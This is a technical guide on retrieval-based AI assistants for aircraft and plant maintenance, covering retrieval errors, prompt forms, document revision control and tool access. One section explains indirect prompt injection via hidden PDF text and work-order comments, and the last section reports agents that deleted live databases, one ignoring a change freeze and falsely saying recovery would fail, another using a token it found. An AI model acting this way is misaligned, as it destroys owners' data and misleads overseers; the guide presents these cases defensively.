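| Cautions and safety notes | 77.50% | 90.50% | 94.50% |
| Specifications | 77.50% | 95.00% | 100% |
| All questions | 68.95% | 88.12% | 93.37% |

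Ha and colleagues give the last figure as 92.87 percent in parts of their text, but the four question types do average 93.37.

Diagrams did worst because a page with a drawing contains few words to match. The perfect score for specifications means only that the correct page was always among the five. For more than a fifth of these questions, another page ranked above it, and the model had to select the right one. If a manual has many similar torque tables, the answer can contain a real number from the wrong place.

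The researchers scored 100 of the composed answers for similarity of meaning to the reference answers, but nobody counted how many answers were safe to follow. Similarity is a poor substitute for that count because an answer that leaves out one safety step can still be very similar to the correct one. No technicians tried the assistant at work.

### How the antenna procedure lost a step

One published failure began with the question "How is a VHF antenna removed from the Cessna 172?" This radio antenna sits on top of the fuselage. Page 337 of the manual's PDF gives three steps for removing it. The technician turns off the aircraft's electrical power at the master switch, removes four screws and washers, and pulls the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect its cable.

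Retrieval returned pages 338, 331, 339, 726 and 725, but missed page 337. The first result, page 338, has a drawing of the same antenna. The writing model, GPT-4.1, therefore had a picture of the parts but no procedure. It turned the parts into steps: disconnect the cable from the base of the antenna, remove the screws and washers, lift off the antenna, remove the gasket if there is one, and check for leftover hardware.

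The composed procedure never mentions the master switch, presumably because a drawing of an antenna wouldn't show it. A technician who followed these steps could be handling the radio's wiring with the power on. The order is wrong too. In the manual, the technician disconnects the cable by pulling the antenna away, and the connector would probably be hard to reach while the screws still hold the antenna down. An experienced mechanic might notice the odd order, but the missing master switch step is harder to notice.

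The prompt could have allowed the assistant to give a procedure only when a retrieved page contains numbered steps for that task. That rule would have had a better chance of stopping this answer than several more obvious safeguards. A filter that checks torques and measurements against the page would have found none to check. The answer cites a figure, so it would have met a requirement to give sources. An instruction to use only the supplied pages might also have failed, because most of the parts in the answer do appear in the drawing.

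Software that retrieves the whole task, from its title to its last step, would solve this problem and another that Ha and colleagues describe, in which someone asks what caution applies when installing an avionics unit called the GIA 63. The procedure starts on page 333, two figures follow, and the caution is on page 336. The search found page 333 but not page 336. Fetching one extra page on either side of each result would have brought in page 337 in the first case, but it would still have missed the caution in this one.

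With either of the other designs, the technician would probably have noticed that this search had failed. A technician choosing from a list of titles would either see the antenna task, open it and read the master-switch step first, or see that the task was missing. A system that copies words would have had only figure labels and text from other pages to choose from, and the result would not have looked much like a removal procedure. A system that composes its answer is riskier after a poor search because it can turn the wrong pages into neat, numbered steps.

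### Can regulated work rest on regenerated text?

Jo's strict reading of the regulations rules out regenerated text. Signé and colleagues take nearly the same position for safety reasons, because they consider the remaining risk of unsupported statements unacceptable. They want every answer to come directly and exclusively from certified manuals. Ha and colleagues agree that technicians must follow approved data, but they still let the assistant compose answers. They expect faster access to bring technicians' work closer to the authorised methods.

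The wording of the rules leaves some room for composed text. The US regulation requires mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's manual but does not require them to read those methods on a particular screen. If a composed answer describes the method exactly, a mechanic who follows it is using the prescribed method. The EU rules allow accurate transcription onto work cards, which supports the same reading.

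A mechanic can only know that a procedure composed by the assistant is exact by opening the manual and comparing the two. By then the composed version has helped the mechanic find the procedure in the manual, and there is little reason to keep working from it. A mechanic who skips the comparison is working from text that nobody has checked. Jo's reading may be stricter than the law requires, but it is a sensible working rule for procedures.

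An assistant can copy certified text word for word and still leave out steps the engineer needs, because nobody has certified its choice of what to copy. The engineer who rigged the Beech 1900D before the Charlotte crash followed genuine steps from the manual but skipped others. An assistant that shows a copied torque value should therefore open the whole task beside it.

An organisation can use different designs for different tasks. Ranking suits procedures, because the technician needs the complete approved text. Copying suits single values, as long as the source page is open alongside. Composing is most useful for summaries of repair history, which have no approved text to copy, and for draft work cards that an authorised person will check.

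### A sample prompt and what software can enforce

The prompt below is for an assistant that finds tasks and quotes values but does not write procedures. It is designed for a model that fills in a fixed form instead of replying in free text. The form has fields for a result (FOUND, NOT FOUND or ASK), a task number, a document, and the positions of the first and last word to copy.

| Line of the prompt | Can software enforce it? | What can still go wrong |
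|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages supplied with this question. | Yes, because the form accepts only documents and positions from those passages | The passages may be out of date or about another task |
| If the user asks how to do something, give the task number. Do not write or summarise steps. | Yes. The form has no field for steps, and software rejects task numbers that are not in the manual | The model may choose a similar task |
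| If the user asks for a value, give the positions of the words that state it, with its unit and conditions. | Partly. Software copies the text and widens it to the whole step | The value may come from the wrong row, or a condition may be on another page |
| Include every warning and caution that applies. | Partly. Software can attach the warnings that the manual's files link to the task | Scanned manuals have no such links, so the technician has to look |
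| Cite the document, revision, task number and page. | Yes. Software fills these in from its own records | The cited page may not answer the question |
| If the passages do not contain the answer, return NOT FOUND and nothing else. | Partly. Software can stop when the search finds nothing | Only the model can recognise that five similar pages all miss the point |
| If the answer depends on the aircraft and the user has not identified it, return ASK. | Yes, if software requires a registration before it searches | The user may enter the wrong registration |
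| Do not judge whether damage is acceptable or work can wait. | Yes. The form has no field for an opinion | The user may treat a quoted limit as a verdict |

Most of the enforcement comes from the form. With the same prompt in an ordinary chat window, software could not enforce the lines about steps and opinions this way, and copying a value exactly would depend on the model.

Software can hold a model to a form in two ways. It can check the output afterwards, as Jo's system does. The other method, constrained decoding, acts while the model is writing. Before each draw, the software removes every token that the form does not allow at that point and shares out the probability among the rest:

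p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈A pⱼ if token i is in A, and 0 otherwise

where pᵢ is the token's original probability and A is the set of allowed tokens. If the form calls for a number from 1 to 50, the model can only write a number from 1 to 50. But it must then write one of them even when none is right, which is the same trap as forced copying. The form therefore needs NOT FOUND among its permitted answers.

*Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) shows how a system without a form can give incomplete answers. The paper extends the Cessna design to a Lycoming aircraft engine and has the system list the tools for each job. The tools come from a fixed table, so the model cannot invent a wrench size. But to find the right row, software has to identify the manual section and task from the model's free-text answer. In two of eight test questions, it picked a single task when the question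 covered a whole section, so the tool list was incomplete. When asked for "cleaning procedures", for example, the system left out the tools for cleaning the crankcase. Ha and Islam attribute this to the lack of a structured prompt template. A form with required fields for section and task would constrain the answer more than a template, although the model could still fill them in too narrowly.

The answer to a third question, about removing a cylinder, listed the correct tools but gave an incomplete procedure because retrieval had missed the page where the procedure continued. The correct tool list could make the whole answer look more trustworthy than it is.

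Prompts for control code can include more instructions that software can check, because programs follow strict rules. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark that runs AI-written PLC programs in simulated plants, uses a system prompt that requires exactly one program, called Main, with no text around it. The program must declare every listed input and output under its exact name and type, and it must never assign a value to an input. Ordinary software can check all of this in a fraction of a second, but these checks would not catch a program that opens the wrong valve.

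### How much does the wording matter?

The organisation depends on the model to follow any lines of the prompt that software cannot enforce. The most direct evidence on whether better wording helps comes from PLC programming, and it is mixed.

*Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* compares 21 fixed prompting techniques on 25 industrial tasks, using Siemens and Beckhoff programming software. Structured prompts more than doubled safety compliance scores compared with unstructured ones and nearly halved the work of correcting code by hand. In this benchmark, the structure of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, a conference paper from June 2026, also reports benefits from prompting techniques. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step significantly increased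 the share of programs that compiled and the share that passed functional tests.

The scores in the 21-technique benchmark come from similarity to reference code, grading by language models and expert review. An important weakness is that the researchers left tests on running equipment for later, so "safety compliance" here means that the code looked right to the graders. The comparison between models was also narrow, because only two models wrote the code.

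A larger test that ran the programs found almost no benefit from structure. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common PLC language. With a plain prompt, 74.63 percent of the programs behaved correctly. The researchers then adapted an earlier method, LLM4PLC, which prompts the model to plan the program first and sends compiler errors back to it for repair. This raised the share of programs that compiled from 84.93 to 90.53 percent, but the share that behaved correctly was almost unchanged at 74.42 percent. The effect varied widely between models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing 7 percentage points worse with the structured method and Qwen3.6-27B doing 6 points better. The choice of model mattered far more than the method in this test, since the best and worst models were 26 points apart with the plain prompt.

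The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the plain prompt that Chen and colleagues used already stated the full requirement and listed every input and output. The unstructured prompts in the other benchmark were ad hoc, so a template may have helped mainly by making people supply information they would otherwise have left out. If so, an organisation should work on what the prompt contains before working on its phrasing. SmartFactoryOWL's *GeneriST*, which describes a programming assistant that Mitsubishi Electric is piloting, suggests how large the effect of added information can be. On 100 test tasks, giving the model a specialised document collection increased the share of programs that compiled from 38 to as much as 87 percent. A program that compiles may still not work correctly, but no change of phrasing in these studies produced a gain close to that size.

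The tone of a prompt also has some effect. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), models wrote correct code more often when the same general programming tasks were worded neutrally than when the wording applied pressure. Stating a rule plainly would probably work better than stressing that lives depend on the answer.

The organisation controls the wording of the system prompt but not what technicians type. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to multiple-choice questions without altering their meaning. The most harmful kind of typing or spacing error lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Rewording the questions reduced Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7, so a prompt that works with one model however it is phrased may depend on its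 exact wording with the model that replaces it.

Technicians often type with gloves on, in poor light or in a hurry, so spelling errors will be common. Jo's results suggest that reordering search results with a language model reduces the effect of these errors. When queries for the maintenance manual contained typing errors, keyword search fell from 87.57 to 63.38 percent recall at 5, while search with Llama reordering fell only from 91.75 to 88.96 percent. A list to choose from is safer than a text box for entries where one wrong character matters most, such as an aircraft registration or a part number.

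## Choosing and maintaining the documents it may search

Entering the right aircraft registration helps only if the software can compare it with labels on the documents. Ordinary search software treats a folder of PDFs as one body of text, so it can return last year's torque value as readily as this year's. Someone has to decide what goes into the collection, record which machines each document covers, and remove documents that no longer apply.

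### Admitting and labelling documents

Most airlines, repair shops and plants have a technical librarian or document controller who receives revisions and issues them to staff. This person should also control which documents enter the assistant's collection. If the software team loads its own copies, the organisation has two collections to maintain, and the assistant's can become outdated without anyone noticing. User uploads and files copied automatically from shared drives should not go into the collection either.

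Before admitting a document, the controller confirms that it came from its issuer and gives it labels that software can filter by. The examples in this table are invented.

| Label | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Manufacturer, regulator, airline or the shop itself | Treating a colleague's note as approved data |
| Revision and dates | Revision 12, valid from 1 June 2026 | Quoting an old page |
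| Effectivity | Serial numbers 101 to 180, after modification B | Quoting a genuine value for a sister aircraft |
| Status | Current, temporary, superseded or withdrawn | Offering a procedure that nobody may use |
| Links | Replaces revision 11; amended by a service bulletin | Missing a later document that changes the page |
| Access rights | Staff working on airline A's aircraft | Showing one customer's data to another |

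Each page or task needs its own label, because revisions often replace only part of a document. When the FAA amended its *Guide for Developing and Evaluating Repair Station and Quality Control Manuals* (2009), it told readers to replace pages i, iii and 32 to 35, dated July 2003, with new ones dated March 2009. A correct copy then contained pages with both dates, so a filter that kept only the latest date would have discarded every page that had not been replaced.

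Manufacturers also issue temporary revisions, which override particular pages until the next regular revision. The controller should link each temporary page to the one it overrides, so the software never shows the old page alone. When the regular revision arrives, someone has to check that it includes the change before retiring the temporary page.

Regulators can require changes to existing manuals. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Textron Aviation Inc. Airplanes* (2026) requires a revision to the airworthiness limitations section of manuals for certain Beechcraft King Air models, after the manufacturer changed the intervals for finding cracks in the wing structure. The PDF in the collection is out of date until someone updates it. A new directive can also replace an older one. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) supersedes a 2024 directive on maintenance limits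 for the A320 family.

A range of serial numbers does not always establish effectivity, because two sister aircraft may receive the same modification a month apart. Software then has to look up each aircraft's modification status when a question is asked, and it will get that status wrong if the aircraft's records are out of date.

### When the newest revision is the wrong one

Keeping only the newest revision of every document can break the rules for a particular job. *Legal Interpretation of "Current" as it Applies to Maintenance Manuals* (Averman, 2010), a memorandum from the FAA's lawyers, explains that a mechanic may in many cases follow an earlier version of a manufacturer's manual, unless the FAA can show that the version is unacceptable. A repair shop working for an airline with its own continuous maintenance programme must follow that programme. A shop with two airline customers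 may therefore need two revisions of the same manual at once, and the status label has to record which customer each revision applies to.

Under eCFR's *Equipment, materials, and data requirements* (2026), US repair shops must also keep certain documents, including manuals and service bulletins, "current and accessible" while they do the relevant work. That duty ends on 11 January 2027, according to ARSA's *Final Rule Alleviates "Current Data" Burden* (2026). ARSA, the repair stations' trade association, petitioned for the change in 2019, arguing that shops were paying for current data they did not use. Shops must still use methods acceptable to the FAA, and the EU still requires current data. The change is a poor reason to relax labelling, because shops that keep more old revisions will have more conflicting pages for an assistant to find.

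### From a page to a search result

Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management*, built an assistant for 50 airworthiness directives that follows a common design. Software extracts the text of each page and cuts it into overlapping pieces. The overlap repeats the end of one piece at the start of the next, so a sentence at the cut is more likely to survive whole. Unlike the Cessna 172 assistant, which makes many embeddings for each page, this one makes a single embedding, or vector, for each piece and one for the question. The software scores a piece by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results:

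sim(q, s) = Σᵢ qᵢ sᵢ

where q is the vector for the question and s the vector for the piece. A second model, called a cross-encoder, reads the question together with each high-scoring piece and puts the pieces in a better order. It is more discriminating but slower, since it can't process the documents before it has the question.

Splitting documents at a fixed length works better for ordinary prose than for maintenance procedures, because a split can separate a warning from the step it applies to. It is safer to split manuals at task boundaries and label every piece with its task, so that software can retrieve the whole task when any piece matches a search.

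On average, the retrieved directives supported 83 percent of the statements in the assistant's answers. One test question asked how to resolve ignition of fibreglass insulation. On a laptop, the assistant gave the repair from the relevant directive, which was to rework or replace air duct assemblies. On a small portable computer, it recommended sleeving and rerouting wires. Rasaq and colleagues report that the model mixed repairs from several related directives. Re-ranking did not prevent this because it changed only the order of the retrieved pieces, all of which still went to the model. The researchers credit re-ranking with more precise retrieval, but left comparing results with and without it for later.

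An effectivity filter would remove directives for other aircraft. But two directives can apply to the same aircraft, so the answer should also keep each directive's repairs separate.

### Two revisions and one torque value

Suppose revision 11 of a manual reads "Torque the pump mounting bolts to 35 N·m". The manufacturer then specifies a different bolt, and revision 12 gives 25 N·m. Nothing else in the procedure changes. A technician working on aircraft 142 asks for the "pump mounting bolts torque".

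The simplest vector counts words. Each revision contains all four words of the question, so each scores 4. The two pages differ only in the number, and the question contains no number to match. A modern embedding model might score them 0.912 and 0.909, but that gap has nothing to do with which revision is in force. If the search returns the old page, the technician overtightens the bolts by 40 percent.

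Software can avoid the tie by comparing labels first:

allowed(a, t, u) = { p : a ∈ E(p), from(p) ≤ t < until(p), u ∈ R(p) }

Here, a is the aircraft, t is the date and u is the user. E(p) is the set of aircraft that page p covers, from(p) and until(p) are the dates between which the page is valid, and R(p) is the set of people who may read it. The similarity search then ranks only the allowed pages. For aircraft 142 today, revision 12 is allowed but revision 11 is not.

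Filtering after the search works less well than filtering before it. If a task has eight nearly identical versions for eight configurations, and their search scores are effectively tied, a search that returns five pages has a 5 in 8 chance of including the right one. In the other 3 cases out of 8, a filter applied afterwards would leave the technician with nothing. Without any filter, the model would have to choose among five pages, at least four of them wrong, by comparing serial numbers and dates in text, a comparison that a database makes exactly every time.

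In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) measured how much labels help, using 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. One question was about version 2.0 of a programming library. Ordinary search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because the pages for later versions all described a setting that 2.0 lacks, and so matched the question better. Across four language models, 34 to 58 percent of answers were correct with ordinary search, and 84 to 94 percent with the researchers' version-aware system.

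Most of that gain came from the labels. With GPT-5.4 mini, ordinary search scored 40.5 percent, a plain filter on document and version scored 85.5 percent, and the full system scored 94.4 percent. The rest of the gain came mainly from questions about what had changed between versions. No single page contains that information, so the full system compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences. When the researchers removed the stored differences, about 88 percent of the wrong answers to such questions were confident errors and the others were refusals. A technician who asks what changed in revision 12 needs this kind of stored comparison.

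The method did less well on amended UK laws, where it raised accuracy from 21–26 percent to 68–75 percent. Long legal texts with small edits resemble maintenance manuals more closely than software documents do, so this result may be more realistic for maintenance. Stuhlmann and colleagues assumed a single line of versions, whereas a manual can have parallel versions for different configurations. They expect filters to extend easily to further labels, but did not test this. Their software read the version from the question, but technicians rarely name a revision, so a maintenance system should take the revision from the aircraft's records.

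### What a model does with an outdated page

If an outdated page gets past the filter, the model is likely to follow it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. They took questions that a model answered correctly without any documents, then asked them again with one outdated document. In one comparison, the document alone made a Llama model wrong on 30 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, and a Qwen model wrong on 37 percent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. Stronger models were also vulnerable. Adding one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

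Telling a maintenance assistant to use only the supplied passages protects well against invented values, but it closely resembles the instruction that made outdated documents more harmful. The model is also unlikely to have learned the torque for a particular pump in training, so it usually has no correct value to compare with an old page.

Software should add a line to every passage giving its period of validity, as a second defence behind the filter, because a date alone is not enough. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 changes in guidance and showed models the same old document twice, once with a date when it was still valid and once with a later date. The dates made only a modest difference. When the text also stated when the guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models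 improved less. Ranking newer documents higher also helped much less. It reduced errors from outdated guidance by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document.

A newer document is harder to find when it uses different words. A technician asking about bolt torque may never find a bulletin titled "Replacement of pump attachment hardware". Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, gives an example from software security in which a question about an unpatched flaw matched the original warning, but the note announcing the fix ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents. Bacellar's two-stage method finds the best match, then looks for later documents about the same item that override it. The table shows how often the first five results included the controlling document and contained no superseded document without its replacement.

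| Collection | Similarity search alone | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| Software security notices | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| US Supreme Court rulings | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| US drug approvals and recalls | 6.4% | 77.4% |

The method depends on identifying the item correctly, which was hardest for the drug records. Identification is easier in aviation because bulletins and directives normally state the models and parts they cover. If the controller records the link when admitting a bulletin, software can attach the bulletin to the manual page without searching for it.

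### Tables, diagrams and scanned pages

When software converts a torque table to plain text, the lines between columns disappear and a number may no longer sit under its heading. Sobhan and Haque (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tried to preserve the meaning of tables by having a language model describe each row in sentences. They also used text recognition on scanned pages and had a second model describe each picture.

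On 50 questions, 35 of them from technical documents, an automatic grader judged the answers 94 percent faithful to the retrieved text. The comparison with an ordinary system used only five questions, one of them about a table. On that question, the new system named both gases in the correct row, while the ordinary one named only hydrogen. One question is too little evidence to show how often the method reads tables correctly.

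Their sample output also appears to contain an error. In a table of cable insulation, the model described a column headed "k" as thermal conductivity. The values, such as 2.3 for cross-linked polyethylene, fit the dielectric constant, an electrical property, and the table's other column lists electrical losses. An automatic grader would count an answer that repeats "thermal conductivity" as faithful because it matches the description in the collection, so a mistake at this stage can pass every later check against the retrieved text.

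The Cessna 172 assistant avoids the conversion by searching images of the pages, though it found diagrams less reliably than other content. An organisation can also use generated descriptions to find a table and then show the technician the original page. For tables of safety-critical values, the manufacturer's structured data files, where available, are better than either method. Flowcharts remain a problem because many fault-finding procedures are flowcharts, and Sobhan and Haque could not extract their logic.

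### Work orders, notes and other informal sources

Approved manuals leave out much of what experienced technicians know, such as which fault keeps returning on a particular aircraft. Informal sources can fill some of these gaps, but they need to be treated differently from the manuals.

| Source | What it adds | Main risk | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's manual | Approved procedures and limits | Wrong revision or configuration | Main source for instructions |
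| Service bulletin | Recent changes and modifications | It may not apply, or nobody has carried it out yet | Show with the manual page it affects |
| Past work orders | Repeat faults and earlier repairs | A past repair may have been wrong or specific to one aircraft | Histories and patterns |
| Technicians' notes | Practical tips and access problems | Unapproved values and shortcuts | Separate collection, with a named reviewer |
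| Open web | General background and supplier information | Unknown origin and revision | Keep out of maintenance answers |
| Model's own memory | Vocabulary and general engineering knowledge | No source to check | Interpreting questions, never supplying values |

In *KEO*, Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) tested what short maintenance records can contribute. They used GPT-4o to turn FAA incident records, each one to three sentences long, into a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by relations such as cause and effect. Each link has a count of how often it occurs. In one example, the link from "fuel tank sumps frozen" to "engine quit" had a count of 21, and the link from "water in the fuel system" to "engine quit" had a count of 8.

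The researchers asked 83 questions about patterns across the records and 50 about what action to take for a particular fault. Models small enough to run locally answered using the graph, ordinary passage search or no records. The table shows the average grades, out of 5, that GPT-4o gave their answers.

| Answering model and question type | No records | Passage search | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, patterns | 3.70 | 4.12 | 4.31 |
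| Phi-4, patterns | 3.68 | 3.90 | 4.09 |
| Gemma 3, actions | 3.75 | 3.84 | 3.86 |
| Phi-4, actions | 4.01 | 4.17 | 3.96 |

Maintenance records improved the models' answers to questions about failure patterns, and the graph helped more than passage search. Records made little difference to answers about what action to take, and Phi-4 did slightly worse with the graph than with no records. The action questions came from a different set of maintenance records, so they tested whether lessons from one set applied to another. These results support using work orders to show a reliability engineer what keeps failing, but give little support for using them to tell a technician what to do. Another model graded the answers, and nobody checked whether the recommended actions were in approved data.

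Counts can also mislead. A collection of incidents omits the frozen sumps that caused no trouble, and a common aircraft will produce more reports than a rare one. If an assistant repeats a popular but mistaken repair and technicians record it again, its count grows.

Informal sources are also often newer than approved ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes this problem in its test collection, which has 18 recent chat messages that give a wrong value, alongside four official versions of each of 60 policies. A system that preferred recent text would tend to choose the chat messages. A search system therefore has to rank documents by issuer before date, and instructions should come only from approved data.

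Approved data sometimes doesn't answer a question that technicians reasonably ask. Ha and Islam found that the manual for their Lycoming engine lists special tools but not ordinary hand tools, so a technician has to find each bolt in the parts catalogue and work out the wrench size. Ha and Islam did this in advance. They matched parts through shared drawings where possible and by hand elsewhere, then used published tables to convert bolt sizes to wrench sizes. A quarter-inch bolt, for example, needs a 7/16-inch wrench.

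The resulting table is useful, but it is a new document that no manufacturer has approved. It needs an owner, an effectivity label and a new check whenever the manual or catalogue changes. Some screw types remained ambiguous, and the table cannot show that a cramped space needs an extension bar. Going beyond approved data is reasonable here because a wrong wrench is usually obvious when it doesn't fit, as long as the screen labels the result as a suggestion. Doing so would be unacceptable for a missing torque value.

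### Text that the model treats as an instruction

A model processes its system prompt as ordinary text, so a sentence in a retrieved document can also act as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The sentence might be hidden in a supplier's PDF as white text on a white page, or typed into the comment field of a work order by anyone with access.

Several checks before a document is admitted make this less likely. The controller should obtain documents through the issuer's authenticated channel and verify the issuer's digital signature if there is one. Software can remove comments and hidden fields, then compare the text stored in the file with the text visible in an image of the page. A person should review any long passage that is in the file but not on the page. Work orders and notes should stay in a separate collection, because the people who write them are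 harder to control.

Scanning documents for suspicious commands works less well in maintenance than in other fields, because maintenance manuals consist largely of commands. "Disregard step 4" could be an attack or a valid temporary revision. Some hostile text may still get through, so the organisation also has to limit the damage the model can do with its tools if it follows that text.

### Confidential data and the choice of hosting

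Manufacturers license their manuals under contracts that may restrict copying, and work orders can reveal a customer's problems. Some technical data is also subject to export controls. US rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled data as an export, even inside the United States, so compliance depends partly on where a cloud server is located and who administers it. Encrypting stored files is not enough to ensure compliance, because the model normally has to process readable text. Labeling export-controlled documents when they are added to the collection lets software withhold them from services and users that are not allowed to have them.

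Running everything on the organisation's own hardware keeps its data in-house. Rasaq and colleagues used a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and most answers took about 4 to 10 seconds, though one took 40. A model with 7 billion parameters made the device unstable, so they used one with 3 billion. Small models can rank task titles almost as well as large ones, but composing answers from several documents is harder. The mixed-up insulation repair came from Rasaq and colleagues' device.

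"Local" may also describe only part of a system. Ai and colleagues ran the answering models locally for security but used GPT-4o to build the graph, because they judged that this earlier stage posed no major security risk. Their source records came from a public database, but an airline doing the same with its own work orders could send all of them to an outside company before any technician asked a question. Buyers should ask where indexing, table description, test grading and answering each take place.

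A cloud service offers stronger models and one central copy to update. It can suit unrestricted manuals if the contract covers where data is stored, how long questions are kept and whether data is used for training. Local hosting still requires access rights, because a shop with two airline customers could otherwise show one airline's records to staff working for the other.

### Taking a document out

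When a manufacturer withdraws a procedure, deleting the PDF leaves pieces of its text and their vectors in the index. Table descriptions, stored answers and links in a knowledge graph may also remain. Each of these needs the identifier of its source document so that software can find and remove them together. The knowledge graph is the most difficult to correct because a single value in it, such as a count of 21, may combine many records. Rebuilding the graph may be easier than subtracting one record from it.

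The organisation should block a withdrawn document in the filter immediately and delete the derived copies afterwards. It also needs to archive the document where the assistant cannot search, since maintenance records must show which data people used. The controller can then use an account with full access to search for an exact sentence from the withdrawn page and confirm that the search returns nothing.

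Tablets used offline are the weak point of this process. A tablet that spends three weeks in a remote hangar without a connection will keep offering a procedure withdrawn during that time, still labelled "current". The tablet should record when it last received updates and stop showing instructions after a set period without them, even though this will sometimes leave a technician without the manual until it reconnects.

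## Granting access to tools and plant systems

Many organisations want an assistant to open work orders or reserve parts as well as answer questions, and for that it needs tools. Once it has them, incorrect text can lead to a wrong record, a wrong purchase or an unexpected machine movement.

### What happens in a tool call

The developer gives the model the name of each tool, its purpose and the values (arguments) it needs. When a technician reports a leaking pump, the model may write a call to "create_work_order" with the arguments "pump P-204", "replace shaft seal" and "priority 2". A separate program, the gateway, reads the call and determines whether to run the tool. If it runs the tool, it returns the result to the model as more text, and the model writes either another call or an answer.

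Until the gateway runs the function, the call is only a proposal, so the gateway is a natural place to enforce a limit. Before running a call, it can check four things:

1. Is this tool on the assistant's list?
2. Is the person who asked allowed to do this?
3. Is every argument within its permitted range?
4. If the action needs approval, has an authorised person approved this exact call?

If the answer to any of these is no, the gateway rejects the call and returns the reason. The model may then try a different call that would have the same effect, so the gateway should end the session after a few rejections.

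The gateway can stop only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run commands on a computer and finds a password there can contact a database directly. Each system therefore also has to restrict the assistant's account.

### Four grades of access

An organisation can give the assistant one of four grades of access to each system:

- Read: it can look things up but change nothing.
- Draft: it can prepare a change, which has no effect until a person carries it out from their own account.
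- Act after approval: the gateway carries out a call once an authorised person has accepted it.
- Never: it has no tool for the action and no account that could perform it.

An assistant with draft access cannot release anything, even if the approval step fails, because its account lacks the permission. With "act after approval", the account has the permission and the gateway blocks unapproved calls, so an error in the gateway's code could let one through. The organisation should use "act after approval" only for actions where such an error would be tolerable.

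The table applies the grades to an assistant in a process plant.

| System | Grade | What the assistant may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual search | Read | Search current documents and open pages | Searching changes nothing, and the technician can check the page |
| Copy of sensor history | Read | Query and plot past readings | Trends help people find faults, and a badly written query cannot slow the plant's own systems |
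| Work orders | Draft | Read old orders and prepare new ones for a planner to release | The next shift acts on a released order |
| Parts ordering | Act after approval | Send an order once a buyer accepts the part, quantity, supplier and price | A wrong order costs time and money, but staff can often cancel it, and they check the part before fitting it |
| Copy of the control program | Draft | Edit, compile and simulate the copy | Errors stay in the copy, and engineers can compare it with the original |
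| Loading a program onto a PLC | Never | Nothing; an engineer loads it after management of change | A wrong program can move machinery before anyone reacts |
| Permits and lockout records | Never | Nothing | Someone's life may depend on the record matching the machine |

Under the last row, the assistant may not even read current lockout and permit records. Lockout means that before people work inside a machine, they switch off its energy sources and put their own padlocks on the switches. A permit records which work may go ahead and under what conditions. If the assistant reads a ten-minute-old copy of these records and reports that a conveyor is locked out, a technician may reach into it just after a colleague has removed the last lock. People should check the locks themselves and try to start the machine before they touch it. However, a planner could reasonably let the assistant search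 an archive of closed permits.

Read access also carries some risk in other settings. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links an outage of Amazon's retail website to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. Removing or labelling the old page might have corrected that advice, but giving the agent read-only access would not have.

### Three live systems that agents damaged

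Software companies gave agents write access earlier and more freely than plants have, so most of the evidence about accidents comes from them.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit that writes and runs software. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's account still had permission to delete data. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it by hand. After an accident, people should check the system itself, because the agent's description of the damage is also generated text and may be wrong.

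Draft access to a test copy would have prevented this loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, chose a similar remedy. According to The Stack, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by Lemkin's company, SaaStr, adds that users had previously lacked a planning-only mode, so the agent could alter live code even while they were discussing ideas with it.

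In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of a customer of Railway, a hosting company. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on something unrelated when it found an access token (a long password for software) on the user's machine and used it to order the deletion. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but one ordered by software took effect immediately. The token also carried the broadest permissions Railway offers. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the customer's founder, who had created the token only to add and remove web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. Railway later recovered the data.

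Deleting live storage should have been graded "never", but leaving a delete tool off the agent's list would not have enforced that grade, because the agent could read a token that allowed deletion. The customer needed to keep the token out of the agent's reach, and Railway needed to make a token with narrow permissions the obvious choice.

The third case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Reuters' summary of the report, a customer system was down for 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one region.

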